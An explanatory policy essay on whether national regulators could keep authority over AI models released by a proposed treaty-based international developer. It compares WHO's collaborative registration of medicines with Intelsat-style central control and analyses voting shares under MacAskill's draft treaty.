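# National regulators' authority over AI models released by an international developer

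## What an international AI developer would be, and what its proposals say about national approval

An international AI developer is an organisation created by treaty, with the exclusive right to build AI models above an agreed threshold. The countries that join the treaty, its member states, would fund it, help govern it and ban companies on their territory from training models above the threshold. Proposals usually define the threshold as an amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps.

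No such organisation exists as of December 2026. The closest is a European laboratory announced on 2 December. According to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland are setting it up with the European Commission by pooling public computing capacity and private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. The founders want to rely less on American and Chinese providers, but those providers will keep building, so the laboratory will be one developer among several. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission also wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an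 international oversight body, which would check what companies build without building anything itself.

The case for a single developer rests mostly on dangers that arise while AI is being built. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis argue that auditing a finished system may come too late, because its abilities can grow quickly during training. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or beats people at most kinds of work.) In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill adds that even a short monopoly would let the developer slow down at dangerous moments and would make the model's weights easier to guard. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

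Both arguments concern who may train a model. They settle much less about its later use, for example by a hospital in Poland or a bank in Kenya. The developer first makes a release decision, which is whether to let the model leave its control or to give users access to it. Local deployment follows when somebody makes the model, or a product built on it, available in a particular country. At present, a private company makes the release decision, and national regulators, such as medicines agencies and consumer protection authorities, apply their own country's law to what reaches the market. The question is whether regulators could still do so if their own government had signed the treaty that created the developer.

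### What three proposals provide on release

Under the MAGIC plan, only one highly secure facility in the world could lawfully train models above a compute threshold, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. Signatory countries would order the cloud-computing companies in their territory to block larger training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues say little about release. They expect MAGIC to begin with narrow systems for scientific problems, and write that the outputs "would have to be verified to pose no safety risks" before release. They don't specify who would verify this, so it could be MAGIC's own staff, an outside auditor or a medicines agency.

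Member states become involved later, once MAGIC has general-purpose systems that it can control. The proposal says that if these are "deployed by member states", the economic gains will need to be distributed fairly. This phrase is weak support for national approval. A state that deploys a system presumably also decides whether to deploy it, but the phrase is only part of a condition about sharing the gains, and a government may deploy a system without having had a regulator examine it.

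The plan gives national authorities a supervisory role over every developer except MAGIC. A footnote sketches two thresholds. Above the lower one, whoever trains a model would have to report to the country where the training takes place and submit to its audits. Above the higher one, training would be illegal by default. The plan leaves aside the legislation needed to ban large training runs, which would apply to MAGIC's would-be competitors. It doesn't mention laws on MAGIC's own products, the kind that a consumer authority applies.

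MacAskill models his organisation on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network, and calls it "Intelsat for AGI". He attaches a draft treaty in plain English. The organisation's monopoly would be less strict than MAGIC's. Members could still train models above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MAGIC figure, if the organisation approved and could verify that the models were not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Powerful private models could therefore be on the market alongside the organisation's own, and ordinary national law would apply to them as it does now. The organisation could also move the threshold, and lowering it would shift more of the market to models that it had built or authorised.

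MacAskill's draft is more definite about release than the MAGIC paper. It divides the organisation's decisions into major ones and all others. The major ones include "When to deploy a model", "When to release the weights of a model", and whether to pass the intellectual property, with the right to commercialise it, to a private company. Member states have their say on major decisions, which need a supermajority of weighted votes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an introduction to the proposal and its companion papers, describes the core idea as giving countries other than the US real influence over a small number of decisions, while leaving the US in charge from day to day.

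A government that objected to a model would thus argue against it inside the organisation, and might lose the vote. The draft has no clause on what that government could then do at home. The scope of the vote is also uncertain. "When" refers to the timing of a release, but regulators more often ask where, for whom and on what conditions a model will be released. Elsewhere in the proposal, MacAskill uses the broader phrase "deployment decisions", which could cover all of these.

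Other parts of the proposal touch on national authority without settling it. MacAskill wants the developer to be able to ban particularly dangerous uses of AI outright, so its rules would apply to its customers as well as its models, and national regulators already oversee those customers. Founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres to guard against the US taking over the project, but shutting down a data centre wouldn't help a country that only wants to keep one model out of its schools. The draft mentions national sovereignty only once, in a commitment not to use AI to violate it, which reads more like a promise against aggression than a rule on market access. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, so the lack of a clause on regulators is more likely an oversight than a decision to exclude them.

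*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have AI talent, data and computing capacity but lack the scale to keep up with the US and China alone. The partnership would not claim an exclusive right to build anything, so it is not an international developer in the full sense. Still, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues are the most explicit of the three groups about how a joint developer might make its models available. In one note, they leave the founding members to choose between licensing the models, having a central entity deploy them with access for members, releasing them openly, or some combination, and assume licensing for illustration. In another, they write that members may determine deployment strategies in light of use cases, "sovereignty considerations" and economic efficiency.

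The two notes do not quite match. One describes a choice by the founding members, which is a joint decision. The other describes deployment strategies that depend on use cases and sovereignty, which sounds more like a decision for each country, though it could also describe a joint one.

Sovereignty in the Blueprint mostly means freedom from foreign suppliers who could cut off service or copy sensitive data. The Blueprint does not discuss a member that wants to be free of the partnership's own model. It does expect members' strong data protection regimes and robust rule of law to make them trusted brokers of reliable AI. That expectation makes little sense unless those laws also apply to the partnership's models, but this is an inference that the Blueprint does not draw.

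None of the three proposals specifies whether a national regulator must also approve a model that the developer has decided to release. In related work, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) lists as one advantage of a single global project that the signatories could "continue to impose restrictions on the unified project as needed". It lists as one drawback that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single signatory. It does not specify whether one signatory could impose a restriction alone, on its own territory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national regulation, including risk assessments before the largest training runs, with a US-led partnership of allies to develop the most advanced AI. This plan includes both national regulators and a joint developer, but it does not specify what the regulators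 may do about the joint developer's models.

Each side could argue that the missing clause supports its position. A government would argue that it kept every power it did not sign away, and that a treaty about training does not change its product law. The organisation could answer that members who agreed to make deployment decisions together, by vote, cannot each make them again nationally.

### How a model would reach a country

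How much this matters in practice depends on how the model is supplied. With remote access, the model stays in the developer's data centres and customers send requests to it over the internet. With licensed weights, a local operator, such as a national cloud company, runs a copy on its own machines under contract. With open weights, the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. The model can also be built into a finished product, such as a diagnostic device or a program for assessing loans, and the buyer may never deal with the developer.

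On each route, a regulator could act on the model, the product or the use. The model is the trained system. A product is something a company builds on the model and offers for a stated purpose. The use is what a particular person or organisation does with it.

Suppose the developer releases a model that reads medical scans well. A software company in a member state uses it to build a tool that flags possible tumours, and a hospital buys the tool to decide which patients a radiologist should see first. The country's medical device regulator later suspects that the model misses tumours in younger patients. The table shows what the regulator could do, assuming national law gives it the usual powers over local firms and hospitals.

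| Route | The model | The product | The use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | The model runs abroad. The regulator can ask the developer for test results or a correction, but may have no means of compelling either. | The regulator can refuse to authorise the software company's tool, or require a warning about younger patients. | The regulator can require a radiologist to look at every younger patient's scan, whatever the tool reports. |
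| Licensed weights | A local operator holds a copy. The regulator can order tests on that copy, or order the operator to switch it off. | The regulator can authorise the tool only with the exact version of the model that it tested. | As with remote access. |
| Open weights | Copies are everywhere. The regulator can order local websites to take the model down but cannot recall what people have already downloaded. | The regulator can act against the software company. If the hospital builds its own tool from the download, there is no seller to act against. | The hospital becomes the main point of control. |
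| Finished product | The model sits inside an imported scanner. The regulator learns about it from the manufacturer's documents and from tests on the scanner. | The regulator can keep the scanner off the market or order a recall. | The regulator can limit the patients for whom the hospital relies on the scanner's findings. |

A national regulator can exercise authority over the hospital whichever route the model is released by, and nearly always over the company that sells or imports the tool. It can exercise authority over the model itself only where someone in the country holds a copy and answers to local law. Licensing comes closest to guaranteeing that. If the founding members of a joint developer chose licensing, as Abecassis and colleagues assume for illustration, they would also give each national regulator someone to deal with.

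Another weakness of remote access for regulators is that the developer can change the model at any time, so a tool that passed its tests in March may behave differently in April even though the software company has not changed it. With open weights, nobody can alter the copies from outside, so a fault discovered later stays in each copy until its holder installs a corrected version.

What a regulator chooses to restrict also determines how much else it stops. If it restricts the tool's use for younger patients, the tool can still be used for everyone else. If it refuses to approve the tool, the country's schools, banks and other hospitals can still use the model. If it blocks the model, it also stops every product that local firms have built on it, including those nobody had complained about.

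Some of what a developer releases would not contain the model. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first outputs to be scientific breakthroughs, perhaps a cure for cancer. The medicines agency would still treat a drug designed by a model as a medicine, and could ask for the usual clinical trials whatever the developer had already verified. National authority is most secure over products like these, and nothing in the three proposals would change that.

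### Applicable law, immunity, reliance and recognition

The table does not show whether a regulator could compel the developer itself. That depends on applicable law and immunity. Applicable law is the set of rules that an organisation is legally bound to follow, whether or not anyone can enforce them against it. Immunity protects an international organisation from courts and enforcement measures, and a treaty or statute usually grants it.

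In the hospital example, a fault in the model might cause a patient's tumour to be missed in a country whose law makes developers pay for such faults. That law may well apply to the international developer. But if the developer has immunity, the patient cannot sue it in the country's courts and the regulator cannot collect a fine from it, unless the organisation agrees to a waiver, which gives up its immunity in one case or for a class of cases. The software company has no immunity, so the patient and the regulator would probably both turn to it, even though it did not cause the fault.

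A regulator must also decide how much weight to give the developer's own safety assessment. Under reliance, a regulator uses another body's assessment but makes its own decision. The device regulator might, for example, accept the developer's findings on cybersecurity but run its own tests on scans from younger patients before deciding. Recognition is a duty to treat another body's approval as valid, subject only to stated exceptions, so the regulator would have to admit the model unless it could show that one of those exceptions applied.

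Reliance and recognition lead to the same result unless the regulator disagrees with the developer. If the regulator's own tests show that a model misses tumours, for example, it can refuse the model under reliance, but under recognition it also needs a treaty exception that covers the failure. If the treaty allows exceptions only for threats to national security, missed tumours may not qualify.

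### Three views of who should decide

Few writers have argued directly about national approval of an international developer's models. The three main views are therefore reconstructed from the proposals' clauses and the practice of comparable institutions, and none of the writers named above has endorsed any of them. One view is that each country should approve the models for itself, using the developer's assessment as evidence, much as medicines agencies use the World Health Organization's findings on medicines. Another is that the international body alone should decide, with member states influencing its decisions through their votes, as they did in Intelsat. The third is that the treaty body should rule on dangers that cross borders, and national regulators on products and uses at home. ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and peace, comes close to this third view. It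 finds a recurring weakness in attempts to govern AI as a whole, and favours coordination only at the narrow set of points where national systems conflict.

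## The view that each country should approve the models for itself, as with WHO-prequalified medicines

On this view, each country would decide for itself whether to allow local deployment, relying on the developer's safety assessment but free to disagree with it. Medicines on the World Health Organization's (WHO's) approved list already reach much of the world this way.

One argument for national approval is that a country's own regulator is likely to hear about harm earlier than the developer and has more reason to treat it as urgent. Suppose again that a model misses tumours in younger patients. The patients live in the country that allowed the tool, as do the doctors who will notice the pattern first. The developer may be on another continent and immune from that country's courts.

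Benefits and risks also vary from country to country. *An overview of WHO Prequalification*, a review by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports that WHO began assessing diagnostic tests partly because HIV tests were found to perform worse in Africa than in Europe or America. A model trained mostly on scans from wealthy hospitals could also perform worse elsewhere. Even if a model performs equally well in two countries, they can reasonably reach different decisions about it. A tool that misses one tumour in ten could help a hospital that has no radiologist, but do harm in a hospital where managers used it to replace one of the two radiologists who read every scan.

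Another argument for national approval is accountability for bad decisions. Parliament can question the head of a medicines agency, and voters can remove the government that oversees it, but neither has such power over the board of an international developer. A government that was outvoted on a release would have to defend the model to its own citizens despite having opposed it.

A second assessment can also catch what the first one missed. Even if each national regulator is unlikely to find a given fault, they can find many more faults together, provided they share their findings. If twenty regulators worked independently and each had a 5% chance of spotting a fault, the chance that at least one would spot it would be about 64%. The chance would be lower if they all relied on the developer's test results, because they would tend to miss the same faults.

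### How WHO's procedure works

Prequalification is WHO's finding that a medicine or vaccine is acceptable in principle for purchase by UN agencies. WHO began the programme in 1987 to help UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buy vaccines. By the end of 2025 it had listed more than 1,700 health products, according to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026). WHO is not a regulator. In most countries, a company cannot sell a prequalified medicine until the national authority has registered it, which means giving permission to market it there. (In the EU, by contrast, a central authorisation covers every EU country at once.)

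WHO's collaborative registration procedure links WHO prequalification to national approval. WHO (2016) set out the terms in Annex 8 of its Technical Report Series 996. It has since released a 2026 draft on the procedure for comment, according to WHO's *Health products policy and standards*. National authorities and companies both take part voluntarily.

The company starts by applying to the national authority for registration. It submits the same technical dossier that WHO approved, along with any local paperwork, samples and fees, and agrees that WHO may share its findings. The authority can decline to use the procedure for a particular product and review it in the ordinary way.

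The product must be the same one that WHO assessed. Under section 3.2, this means it must have the same dossier, manufacturing chain and processes, specifications, and essential product information, such as approved uses, doses and warnings. The brand name and the language of the leaflet can differ.

Within 30 days of the company's consent, WHO shares its full assessment and inspection reports, and any laboratory results, with the authority through a restricted website. The reports contain confidential details that WHO leaves out of the versions it publishes. The authority normally nominates up to three people to receive the reports, and each signs a confidentiality undertaking.

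The authority then has 90 calendar days to decide, not counting the time the company spends answering questions. (WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medical products* gives the aim as 90 working days, which is about five weeks longer.) The authority decides how much to check. It can repeat the whole review or adopt WHO's conclusions without further scientific work. WHO recommends something in between, where the authority confirms that the product is the same and examines only what depends on local use, such as whether a medicine will keep in the country's climate.

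Under section 3.7, the rule that matters most for this view, the decision whether to register a product "remains the prerogative and responsibility of each participating authority". This is reliance rather than recognition, and WHO cannot overrule the authority. An authority that disagrees with WHO must report its decision within 30 days and give its reasons. It must do the same if it approves the product on different terms, for example by adding a warning or excluding a group of patients.

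WHO and national authorities continue to cooperate after a product is registered. When WHO accepts a change to the product, such as a new manufacturing site, the company has 30 days to submit it to the national authorities whose rules cover that kind of change. WHO shares its own assessment of any change that calls for regulatory action, and assumes that an authority agrees unless it objects within 30 days. If the nationally registered and prequalified versions no longer match, WHO removes the product from its list of products registered through the procedure.

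WHO also tells the authorities when it suspends or delists a product. An authority that withdraws a product has to tell WHO, promptly if there are safety concerns. WHO then passes this on to the other authorities that registered the product through the procedure.

### Speed, take-up and disagreement

By December 2025, 69 national authorities and the Caribbean Community, a regional body, had joined the procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), the department's annual report. Countries had made 1,712 registrations, 198 of them in 2025, through this procedure and related ones for diagnostic tests, mosquito control products and products that a trusted national regulator has already assessed.

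The procedure is much faster than ordinary review. Rethink Priorities reported median registration times of 75 to 119 days with it between 2013 and 2020, and estimated that ordinary review in a low- or middle-income country takes at least two years. In Kenya, ordinary review took an average of 33 months in 2022. Delays also add up across countries. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* examined products that WHO prequalified between 2009 and 2012, when the procedure was at most a pilot. It typically took four to seven years from a company's first application anywhere to registration in the last of 20 countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

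Authorities don't always keep to the timetable. In 2025 they registered 53% of prequalified products within 90 days, compared with 69% in 2024 and a target of 60%.

Most of this experience comes from generic medicines, which are copies of drugs that regulators already know. A new AI model would have more in common with a new drug or a vaccine, and the record for those is mixed. New drugs often go through a related procedure for products that a trusted national regulator has assessed. Roldão Santos's *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* reports yearly median times for that procedure of 76 to 131 working days from 2021 to 2025, including companies' response time. Some decisions were much quicker. In November 2025 Zambia approved lenacapavir, an HIV prevention drug, in 12 working days, and Zimbabwe took 18. The procedure for prequalified vaccines has barely started, with one registration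 recorded in 2025 against WHO's target of 35.

It is harder to tell how often countries disagree with WHO. According to WHO's *FAQ* (2018), authorities rarely decline to use the procedure. Declining is not a refusal of the product, which the authority may still approve after an ordinary review. The *FAQ* adds that WHO does not generally expect authorities to reach a different conclusion from its own. WHO's annual performance indicators cover the number and speed of registrations but not refusals. If refusals are rare, that could be because WHO's assessments are good, or because small authorities seldom feel able to contradict them.

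### The dapivirine ring

The dapivirine ring, a vaginal ring containing a drug that reduces a woman's risk of HIV, was prequalified but did meet resistance. The European Medicines Agency gave a positive opinion on its use in developing countries in July 2020. WHO prequalified it that November, according to *Dapivirine ring for women's HIV prevention receives WHO prequalification* (2020), from the International Partnership for Microbicides (IPM), the non-profit behind the ring. IPM planned to take the ring to African regulators through the sister procedure because the European agency had already assessed it.

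Kenya and Zimbabwe approved the dapivirine vaginal ring in July 2021, according to *Access to the Dapivirine Vaginal Ring* (2022), a timeline by the HIV prevention advocacy group AVAC. *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* describes WHO prequalification as instrumental in Zimbabwe's quick review.

IPM had also applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in March 2021 according to Positively Aware's *This PrEP method is still a desirable option in the U.S*. It withdrew the application on 9 December 2021. IPM (2021) explained that the FDA thought the data unlikely to support approval, given the options American women already had for preventing HIV. These included Truvada, a pill that is highly effective when taken daily. WHO kept its recommendation of the ring, according to EATG's *WHO continues to support its conditional recommendation for the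 dapivirine vaginal ring* (2021). The FDA never formally refused the ring. The US doesn't take part in WHO's procedure, so the FDA had no duty under it to give WHO its reasons.

South Africa approved the dapivirine vaginal ring in March 2022, and Uganda and Zambia followed in April. That month Tanzania's regulator issued a preliminary rejection, which IPM appealed. AVAC's timeline omits the reasons for the rejection. By November 2023 the ring had approval or import permits in 11 countries in East and Southern Africa, according to Population Council's *Innovative HIV prevention product for women that promotes choice* (2023). AVAC's *Dapivirine Vaginal Ring Regulatory Approval* (2026) lists some appeals as still open in January 2026.

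The American outcome supports the argument that benefits differ by country. The FDA compared the ring with what American women could already use, while regulators in eastern and southern Africa were considering it for a region where IPM saw an urgent need. The American and Tanzanian cases are not evidence that a second check catches errors, because nobody showed that WHO or the European agency had made an error.

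Uganda and Zambia approved the ring in the same month that Tanzania rejected it, which is some evidence against the common worry that one objecting country could hold up all the others under national approval.

### What a regulator would receive

If countries copied this procedure for AI, the developer would apply to a national regulator with a file on the model. The file would need to identify the exact version, describe how the developer trained it and on what kinds of data, and report its test results, including the tests it failed. It would also list the uses the developer supports and those it warns against. Instead of inspecting a factory, inspectors might look at how the developer runs its tests and protects the model's weights.

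For the scan-reading model, the device regulator would probably first check the results for each age group and type of scanner. If the developer had tested few scans from younger patients, or none from the older scanners in the country's hospitals, the regulator could run the model on a few hundred local scans before deciding. It could accept the rest of the file as submitted.

General-purpose models fit the procedure less easily than medicines do. A medicine has a short list of approved uses, and usually one national authority judges them all. A single AI model might read scans, assess loans and mark exams. The medical device regulator, the banking supervisor and the education ministry would all need the file, and they might reach different decisions. In practice, each would approve either the model for a particular purpose or a product that a company had built on it.

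WHO's "same product" test would also need translating. The table gives the closest equivalents.

| What must be the same for a medicine | Closest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|
| The product dossier | The description of the model and the full record of its tests |
| The manufacturing chain, processes and controls | The weights, together with the instructions, filters and tools that the developer adds to them |
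| The specifications of the ingredient and finished product | The minimum results on agreed tests |
| The approved uses, doses and warnings | The permitted uses, limits and warnings |

The second row would cause the most trouble, because two hospitals could use identical weights and still get different answers if a software company had given each hospital's model different instructions or connected it to different records. The regulator would therefore have to check the finished tool as well as the model, even if the developer's file was complete.

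Approval of AI models would also have to take language into account. WHO ignores the language of a medicine's leaflet because it does not affect how the tablets work. An AI model, however, may give worse answers in Swahili than in English, so a regulator in Tanzania would want test results in Swahili before treating the model as the same product in both languages.

### Approving a model that keeps changing

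WHO's procedure suits products that change slowly. If the developer updates the scan-reading model every three weeks and the device regulator takes the full 90 days to decide, the developer will have issued four more versions in that time, and the regulator may be approving a version that is no longer available.

The rules for later changes wouldn't solve this. Once WHO shares its assessment of a change, an authority has 30 days to object, and silence counts as consent. With an update every three weeks, each new version would arrive before the time to object to the last one had run out. A busy regulator might soon stop objecting at all.

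Keeping up with changes can be difficult even for medicines and vaccines. In 2025 WHO gave a first response within 90 days to only 27% of reportable changes to prequalified vaccines, against a target of 80%, although it met the same deadline for every major change to a finished medicine. National regulators have also relied on one another's assessments of changes in 28 pilot projects so far. Most approvals made this way came within six months, compared with several years by the traditional route. An AI model updated every three weeks would go through eight versions in six months.

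One solution is to freeze each approved version. The developer would keep it available for a fixed time, perhaps a year, and hospitals would use only that version until the regulator had cleared a newer one. This is fairly simple with licensed weights, because the local operator holds its own copy. With remote access, the country would depend on the developer to keep the old version running, so the treaty or a contract would have to require it. Freezing also creates a safety risk, because hospitals would keep using a version with faults the developer had already corrected elsewhere.

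Regulators could also sort changes by their likely effect, as WHO does for medicines. A company can make the most minor changes immediately and report them annually, while major ones need an assessment first. The size of a change to an AI model would be a poor guide to its effect, because a small amount of extra training can alter the model's behaviour considerably. The regulator and the developer could instead agree in advance on tests and the results each update must achieve.

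For example, the device regulator might keep a private collection of local scans and require every new version to find at least as many tumours in each age group as the approved version, without raising more false alarms. An update that passed could go into use with a notice to the regulator, while one that failed would wait for a full review.

A computer could run a test like this much faster than a review, so the regulator could keep pace with frequent updates. But the test would detect only the faults that the regulator had thought to look for. If a new version became worse at explaining its findings to doctors, a test that counted tumours wouldn't reveal it. The regulator would still need reports from hospitals and the power to make hospitals return to the previous version.

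Frozen versions and agreed tests look workable for a tool with one purpose. Nobody could write tests for every use of a general-purpose model, so regulators would have to concentrate on the few uses where mistakes do the most harm.

### Where the comparison with medicines is weak

WHO assesses products that other organisations make. The international developer would be assessing its own models, when its members had already spent large sums on them and were waiting for the benefits. WHO does have some financial ties to the companies it assesses, and Rethink Priorities estimated that manufacturers' fees cover roughly a third of the department's costs. But WHO can reject one company's product and list a competitor's, whereas the developer would be rejecting its own work.

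Supporters of national approval can reply that this makes a second check more necessary, but it also means the check takes more work. A medicines agency saves time by relying on WHO because it trusts WHO to have looked for problems. A regulator that doubted the developer's file would have to repeat much of the work and would find it hard to keep to the short timetable.

The treaty organisation could help by setting up a separate assessment office, with its own staff and no part in building the models, and by letting national experts take part in the original tests. WHO's procedure already allows national authorities to join its assessments and inspections when resources permit, and staff from Zimbabwe's regulator have done so.

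The procedure also depends on the company's consent, which would give an international developer too much control. A company can leave at any time, and the national authority must then stop using the information that WHO gave it. If the developer were both the company and the assessor, it could cut off a regulator that asked awkward questions. The treaty would therefore have to require the developer to share the file.

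Another difference is that most medicines have substitutes. The FDA could be doubtful about the dapivirine ring partly because American women had a daily pill. A country that refused the only supplier's most capable model might find nothing comparable, and the disadvantage of going without could make its legal right to refuse hard to exercise.

Instead of refusing a model, a regulator can restrict how people use it, just as a medicines agency can approve a drug for fewer patients. The alternative to a model depends on the task. For reading scans, it may be a radiologist or an older program, and a country with enough radiologists loses less by waiting. A wrong refusal does more harm when a country lacks substitutes, but that doesn't mean the developer would judge local needs better than the regulator.

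The most serious practical difficulty is that many regulators are small. WHO finds that 70% of countries have inadequate or weak systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines. Rethink Priorities reports that national agencies in Southern Africa have between four and 50 reviewers each. These agencies also see few new drugs. *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2021) found that some countries in the region had received no applications for new active substances in two years. Assessing an advanced AI model would require specialists and computing power that a medicines agency has had no reason to acquire.

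WHO's procedure exists largely because of this problem. A small authority can rely on most of the shared file and spend its time on one or two local questions. It can also pool its reviewers with its neighbours'. Reviewers working jointly in the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, have recommended 211 products for national registration since 2013, and those in the East African Community have recommended 158 since 2015. Each country then makes its own decision. Neighbouring countries could review an AI model together in the same way, particularly if they shared a language or bought similar hospital equipment.

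Regulators can also improve. In 2025 Ethiopia became the ninth African country to reach the level at which WHO considers a medicines regulator stable and well-functioning. WHO expects countries to need prequalification less as more of them reach that level. But the shared assessor needs secure funding too. WHO's regulation and prequalification department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 amid cuts in international aid.

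These measures make national approval feasible, but they don't give every country an equal say. Rethink Priorities cites a study in which 23 countries accepted prequalified vaccines without registering them. Many international donors buy only products that WHO has prequalified or a trusted regulator has approved, so decisions made elsewhere already determine much of what poorer countries receive. A regulator that approved an AI model by adopting the developer's findings unread would provide no second check, even though its approval would legally be a national decision.

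Supporters can answer that such a country keeps the power to look more closely when something goes wrong and benefits from other countries' work in the meantime. If a larger regulator found that the scan-reading model missed tumours in younger patients, an alert system like WHO's would pass the finding to smaller regulators. They could then restrict the tool without having to find the fault themselves.

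## The view that the international body alone should decide, as Intelsat did for its satellites

A treaty could leave the decision to release a model entirely to the developer's governing board. Member states would vote on each release, and no national regulator could block a model the board had approved. The main precedent is Intelsat, which ran its satellites for about thirty years without a licence from any country.

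### The case for a single decision

The main argument for this view is that some harms from AI would cross borders. If a model can help someone design a dangerous virus, a country that allows its release puts other countries at risk too. Separate national checks make it more likely that someone finds a fault, but they also make a wrongful release more likely if any one country can authorise it. If any of twenty countries could authorise the developer to publish a model's weights, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly agreeing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Once the weights were published, anyone in the world could download them.

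This is a good reason not to let any single country authorise a release, but a weaker reason to stop a country from refusing a model that the board has already released, because a refusal usually affects only that country.

Supporters of this view need a case where one country's refusal endangers others, and the most convincing one involves an urgent correction. Suppose the developer discovers that criminals can use a model to break into computer networks, and it wants every operator to switch to a corrected version within a day. If one country's regulator insists on reviewing the corrected version for 90 days, criminals could use the old one there to attack networks anywhere. The board therefore needs the power to withdraw a model everywhere, but it is less clear that it needs the power to make a country accept one.

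A single decision could also be better informed. The developer's staff can test a model throughout its training and examine the weights directly, while most national regulators would see only the finished model. If few people can assess the most advanced AI, one well-staffed review may find more problems than fifty understaffed ones. This argument holds only if the reviewers do not answer to the people who built the model.

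National vetoes would also give governments bargaining power. A government with a large market could delay a harmless model until the developer agreed to build a data centre there. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill lists closing markets to AI products among the threats other countries could use to persuade the US to join the project. Those countries could make the same threat after joining, unless the treaty ruled it out.

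Finally, national authority over the developer would be unequal. MacAskill's draft puts half of the project's computing capacity in the US. If regulators could give orders to the developer itself, American officials could enforce their orders at the data centres there, while officials in New Zealand could act only on what reached New Zealand. The other members would depend on American law for a model they had helped pay for. Supporters conclude that no member's authorities, especially the host's, should be able to direct a common organisation.

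### Why an organisation might need independence

The legal basis for this view is a principle lawyers often call functional necessity, which holds that an international organisation should have the protection it needs for its task. States create these organisations to do together what they cannot do as well alone. If every member's courts and regulators could command the organisation, it might receive contradictory orders. For example, one country could tell it to publish a safety record that another had told it to keep secret. In practice the host country would usually prevail, because its police could enter the building. Independence is meant to prevent this by making members settle their disagreements inside the organisation, under rules they have all accepted.

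Intelsat's founding treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), followed this approach. It put the headquarters in Washington and required the US to negotiate a separate agreement on Intelsat's immunities there. Other members were to grant immunities under a protocol. Officials were protected from legal process for what they did "in the exercise of their functions", and staff had to avoid any action incompatible with their responsibilities to Intelsat.

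Functional necessity also limits the protection an organisation can claim. An AI developer could reasonably want protection from a host government that tried to seize its weights or order a training run. It would have a weaker case for protection from a medical regulator that required a warning on a hospital tool. A single set of rules would be cheaper to follow, but companies that sell medical devices already deal with many countries' rules.

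An international body's independence doesn't necessarily free its members from responsibility. *Crossing a Rubycon?* (von der Dunk, 2013) explains that under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, both an international organisation and its participating states are responsible for complying with the treaty, and a state with a complaint can take it directly to one of the members. If an AI treaty copied this rule, a government could have to answer to other countries for a release it had voted against, so it would have good reason to want more control over releases than a vote provides.

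### What a vote would be worth

A country's say in the international body's decisions depends on the voting rules. In MacAskill's draft for Forethought, votes are proportional to equity. The US would hold 52%, and the eight other founding members (Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the UK) would hold 15% between them. The draft doesn't divide the 15%, but an equal split would give each country just under 1.9%. Another 10% is reserved for all countries in good standing, broadly those that have not trained large models without permission or attacked a member. The remaining 23% is for sale to other countries and to companies.

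A release needs two thirds of the votes. The US could block any release by itself, because everyone else together has only 48%. If every share carried a vote, the US and the eight other founders would have 67%, just enough to approve a release even if every non-founder objected. If one of the eight objected, the remaining founders would have about 65% and would need some support from non-founders.

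But companies that buy shares get no votes, and the draft doesn't make clear whether the two thirds is a fraction of all equity or only of voting equity. Its phrase "vote share" suggests voting equity. If so, every share a company bought would increase the weight of the American vote. The table assumes that countries vote all of the reserved 10% and that the eight smaller founders have equal shares.

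| Who holds the 23% for sale | US share of votes | What the US would need to approve a release |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of it | 52% | All eight other founders, or similar support from other countries |
| Countries and companies hold half each | 59% | Four of the eight, or similar support from other countries |
| Companies hold all of it | 68% | No other country |

In the last row, the US could release a model against the wishes of every other country. It could also do so before any of the 23% had been sold, if unsold shares did not count.

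MacAskill doesn't appear to intend this, because he promises meaningful constraints on American power over the most important decisions in the main part of his note. A table there adds a second test, that at least two thirds of the founding members agree. That means six of the nine, so the US would need five of the other eight, and any four founders could block a release. Four of the smaller founders would together hold only about 7.5% of the equity. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this test, which may be the most valuable rule in the proposal for a small founder.

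Even with the second test, one small founder could not block a release alone. Suppose the US is in favour, the weighted vote has passed, and each of the other seven founders is equally likely to vote either way. The eighth founder's vote would then decide the result only if exactly four of the seven voted in favour, which would happen about 27% of the time.

Countries outside the founding group, such as France, Poland and Kenya, would have much less influence. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. If 190 countries qualified for the half of the reserved equity that is split equally, each would receive less than 0.03% from it. The EU could join and buy a larger stake, but its member countries would then have to agree on a position before each vote.

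MacAskill accepts that these shares are unrepresentative. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another posting of the same note, he says he assumes the US would not join with less influence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also favours fixed voting power over one vote per country, under a temporary arrangement. In the draft, members would agree permanent rules within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Small members could ask for more then, but they would be negotiating with a developer that already had the technology.

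A vote on the board and a national veto give a small member different powers. Suppose New Zealand thinks that a model for reading medical scans needs more testing on younger patients. If it persuades the board to require the tests, patients in every country benefit, which a veto could not achieve. If it loses the vote, its own hospitals may receive the model without them. A veto would let New Zealand keep the model out of its hospitals even if the other members disagreed, provided that it could enforce the decision.

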